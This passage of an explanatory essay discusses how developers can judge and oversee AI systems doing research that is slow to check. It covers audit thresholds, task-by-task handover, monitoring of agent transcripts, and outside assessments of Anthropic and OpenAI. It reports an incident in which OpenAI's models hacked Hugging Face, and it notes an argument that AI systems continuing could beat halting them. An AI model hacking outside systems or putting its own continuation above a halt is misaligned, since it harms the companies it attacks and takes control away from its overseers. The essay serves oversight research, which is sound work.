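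Developers can sometimes change the decision instead of collecting more evidence. For example, a hospital could limit the loss if the report is wrong by trying a new guideline in just one department and comparing the results with its existing practice.

### Handing over work task by task

Developers can trust AI systems fully on some tasks while people restrict or check them on the rest, as Greenblatt's Redwood Research post describes. He expects this to matter well before developers hand over nearly everything. For example, if the systems are trustworthy at everything except strategic decisions, people could keep making those decisions until a later system is good enough. The work would go more slowly, but that may be acceptable for a while.

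Carlsmith would start with empirical research, where experiments can show that an idea is wrong. He contrasts this with conceptual research, such as philosophy and much long-range forecasting, which people have to judge mainly by thinking and arguing about it. Because the distinction depends on how people can evaluate the work, he does not count Einstein's work on relativity as conceptual research. It was a conceptual breakthrough, but mathematics and experiments could test it.

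He then proposes using AI systems that are good at empirical research to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. These systems could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could also build a simulated society, ask other systems to forecast its future, and run the simulation to check the forecasts. Success at forecasting a simulated society would be limited evidence about forecasting the real one.

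### When to step back

Before handing a task to an AI system, the evaluator and the developer should agree on which results would lead them to give it back to people. Otherwise, developers who have come to depend on the system may explain away each new failure.

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and experts audit ten random outputs a month, which takes 400 hours. One possible rule is to resume checking every output if the audits find three or more errors in a month. This would cause a false alarm in about 7% of months, or nearly once a year. If reliability fell to 60%, the chance of triggering the rule in any given month would be 83%. If it fell only to 80%, the chance would be 32%, so the drop could go unnoticed for several months. Requiring four errors would reduce false alarms to about 1% of months, but it would also lower the monthly chance of detecting a fall to 60% reliability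 from 83% to 62%.

Some events should lead to a review without waiting for the count. One serious error of a kind nobody anticipated may reveal a flaw in all earlier tests. A new model version or type of task also makes old audits less relevant. Since each audit takes about a week of work, developers should hold back any output that would lead to an irreversible action until that output has been checked.

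Greenblatt thinks oversight should continue even after developers hand over nearly all the work. The AI systems' job would include reassessing the arrangement and bringing people back if that seemed better than the alternatives. But he adds that letting the systems continue could be safer than halting them if people have very little time and the systems are better at repairing the problem. Developers would need good evidence that the systems are better at this before things went wrong, and a system with poor judgement may also misjudge whether it needs help.

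### How much assurance is possible

Greenblatt, Carlsmith and the Institute's researchers all expect AI systems to do important research that people struggle to check. They disagree about how much assurance people can get, even setting aside sabotage, which they treat as a separate problem.

Greenblatt expects tests to help developers improve their systems but not to provide high assurance. His best reason for relying on the systems anyway is that human researchers have the same difficulty. They disagree enormously about AI safety, yet he thinks judgement as good as that of several thoughtful but disagreeing researchers would be enough. Mistakes within the range of their disagreement might make the work five times slower without ruining it. The first systems would not need to be perfect if they were good enough to improve their successors.

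Greenblatt tentatively estimates a more than 90% chance that such systems would manage the risks if they had a small or moderate lead, such as one month, over other dangers. This assumes that the handover starts well, but evaluators would struggle to establish whether a system is good enough at the start. He also says that a rushed handover would carry huge risks and that more time would be much better.

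The Institute's researchers are more worried about false confidence. Their strongest argument is that a safety assessment can be badly wrong even when nobody has sabotaged it and every paper behind it has passed careful review, because the errors that reviewers miss may all skew the assessment in the same direction. They show that this could happen, but not how often it would.

Carlsmith is more optimistic, partly because he aims only for AI systems that match the best human researchers, which does not require people to judge vastly superhuman work. He also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Somebody who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still consider its authors' reputations and the peer review it went through. For an AI system, evidence about the process includes how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks that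 are harder to check, and what researchers can learn from its internal workings.

His strongest reason for optimism is that progress on checkable research can produce better ways to judge the rest. Companies in many fields also have a financial incentive to solve the same evaluation problems. However, he concedes that people have a weak record of judging conceptual research, some of which will probably be necessary for building superintelligence safely.

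Carlsmith's approach is practical for slow-to-check tasks, where an evaluator can test its predictions with full checks. The Institute's objection is much harder to answer for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Researchers could test part of the objection by taking questions that later evidence settled and having reviewers who don't know the outcome use AI-written research to reach an overall conclusion and state their confidence. If conclusions held with 95% confidence were wrong 30% of the time, the Institute's worry would be justified for that kind of question.

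### How AI developers judge research work now

AI developers already use their own systems for research that is slow to check. Much of what they publish about this use measures how much work the systems do or how much faster staff think they work, rather than how often the results are correct.

One method is to ask employees who use the system. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53, and studied data on how staff used its coding tool. According to gentic.news, a secondary source, 130 research staff polled in March 2026 gave a median estimate of about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview. People who work with a system every day may notice problems that no benchmark covers. But outsiders can see their reported answers but not the work behind them, and an employee who produces four times as much may also produce more errors.

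Anthropic also used a staff survey in its February 2026 report on the risks from automated research. METR (2026) concluded that this part of the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and the level of detail in its questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer similar surveys accurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not settle how informative later surveys are.

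In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and was not fully autonomous in any area.

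Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists. Outsiders cannot repeat the ratings without the internal records. Even perfectly accurate ratings would not measure reliability, because Claude can lead a study that reaches the wrong conclusion.

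The same post describes how Anthropic monitors about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most urgent. This may be a sensible way to find dangerous behaviour, but Anthropic cannot use those 50 transcripts to estimate how often the agents' ordinary research is wrong, because they are not a random sample.

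Outside evaluators can see more when a company gives them access to internal data and staff, as Anthropic did for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR studied the data for about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. It cautioned that this might not be true of messy, harder-to-define tasks, which include much of the work that is slow to check.

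The public still cannot verify most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up AI development. Readers therefore have to rely mostly on METR's competence and independence, which is what Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

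The staff surveys, the index and METR's assessment also share sources. If employees overestimate Claude's contribution, their survey answers will be too high, and the ratings based on their Slack messages may be too. METR also had unreleased models' benchmark scores, which would not contain that error.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's post also mentioned a pause in some training after its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI took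 this step back because of an incident rather than a poor audit result.

OpenAI chose the definition and took the measurements itself, so outsiders can verify little of the claim directly. They can test the models OpenAI releases, but they need comparable tasks. Reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote for the NeurIPS test, but those agents had to answer open-ended questions, which is harder than the work in OpenAI's definition. A fairer test would use well-defined tasks that take a few days and whose results are not yet published, and would record every time a person had to step in.
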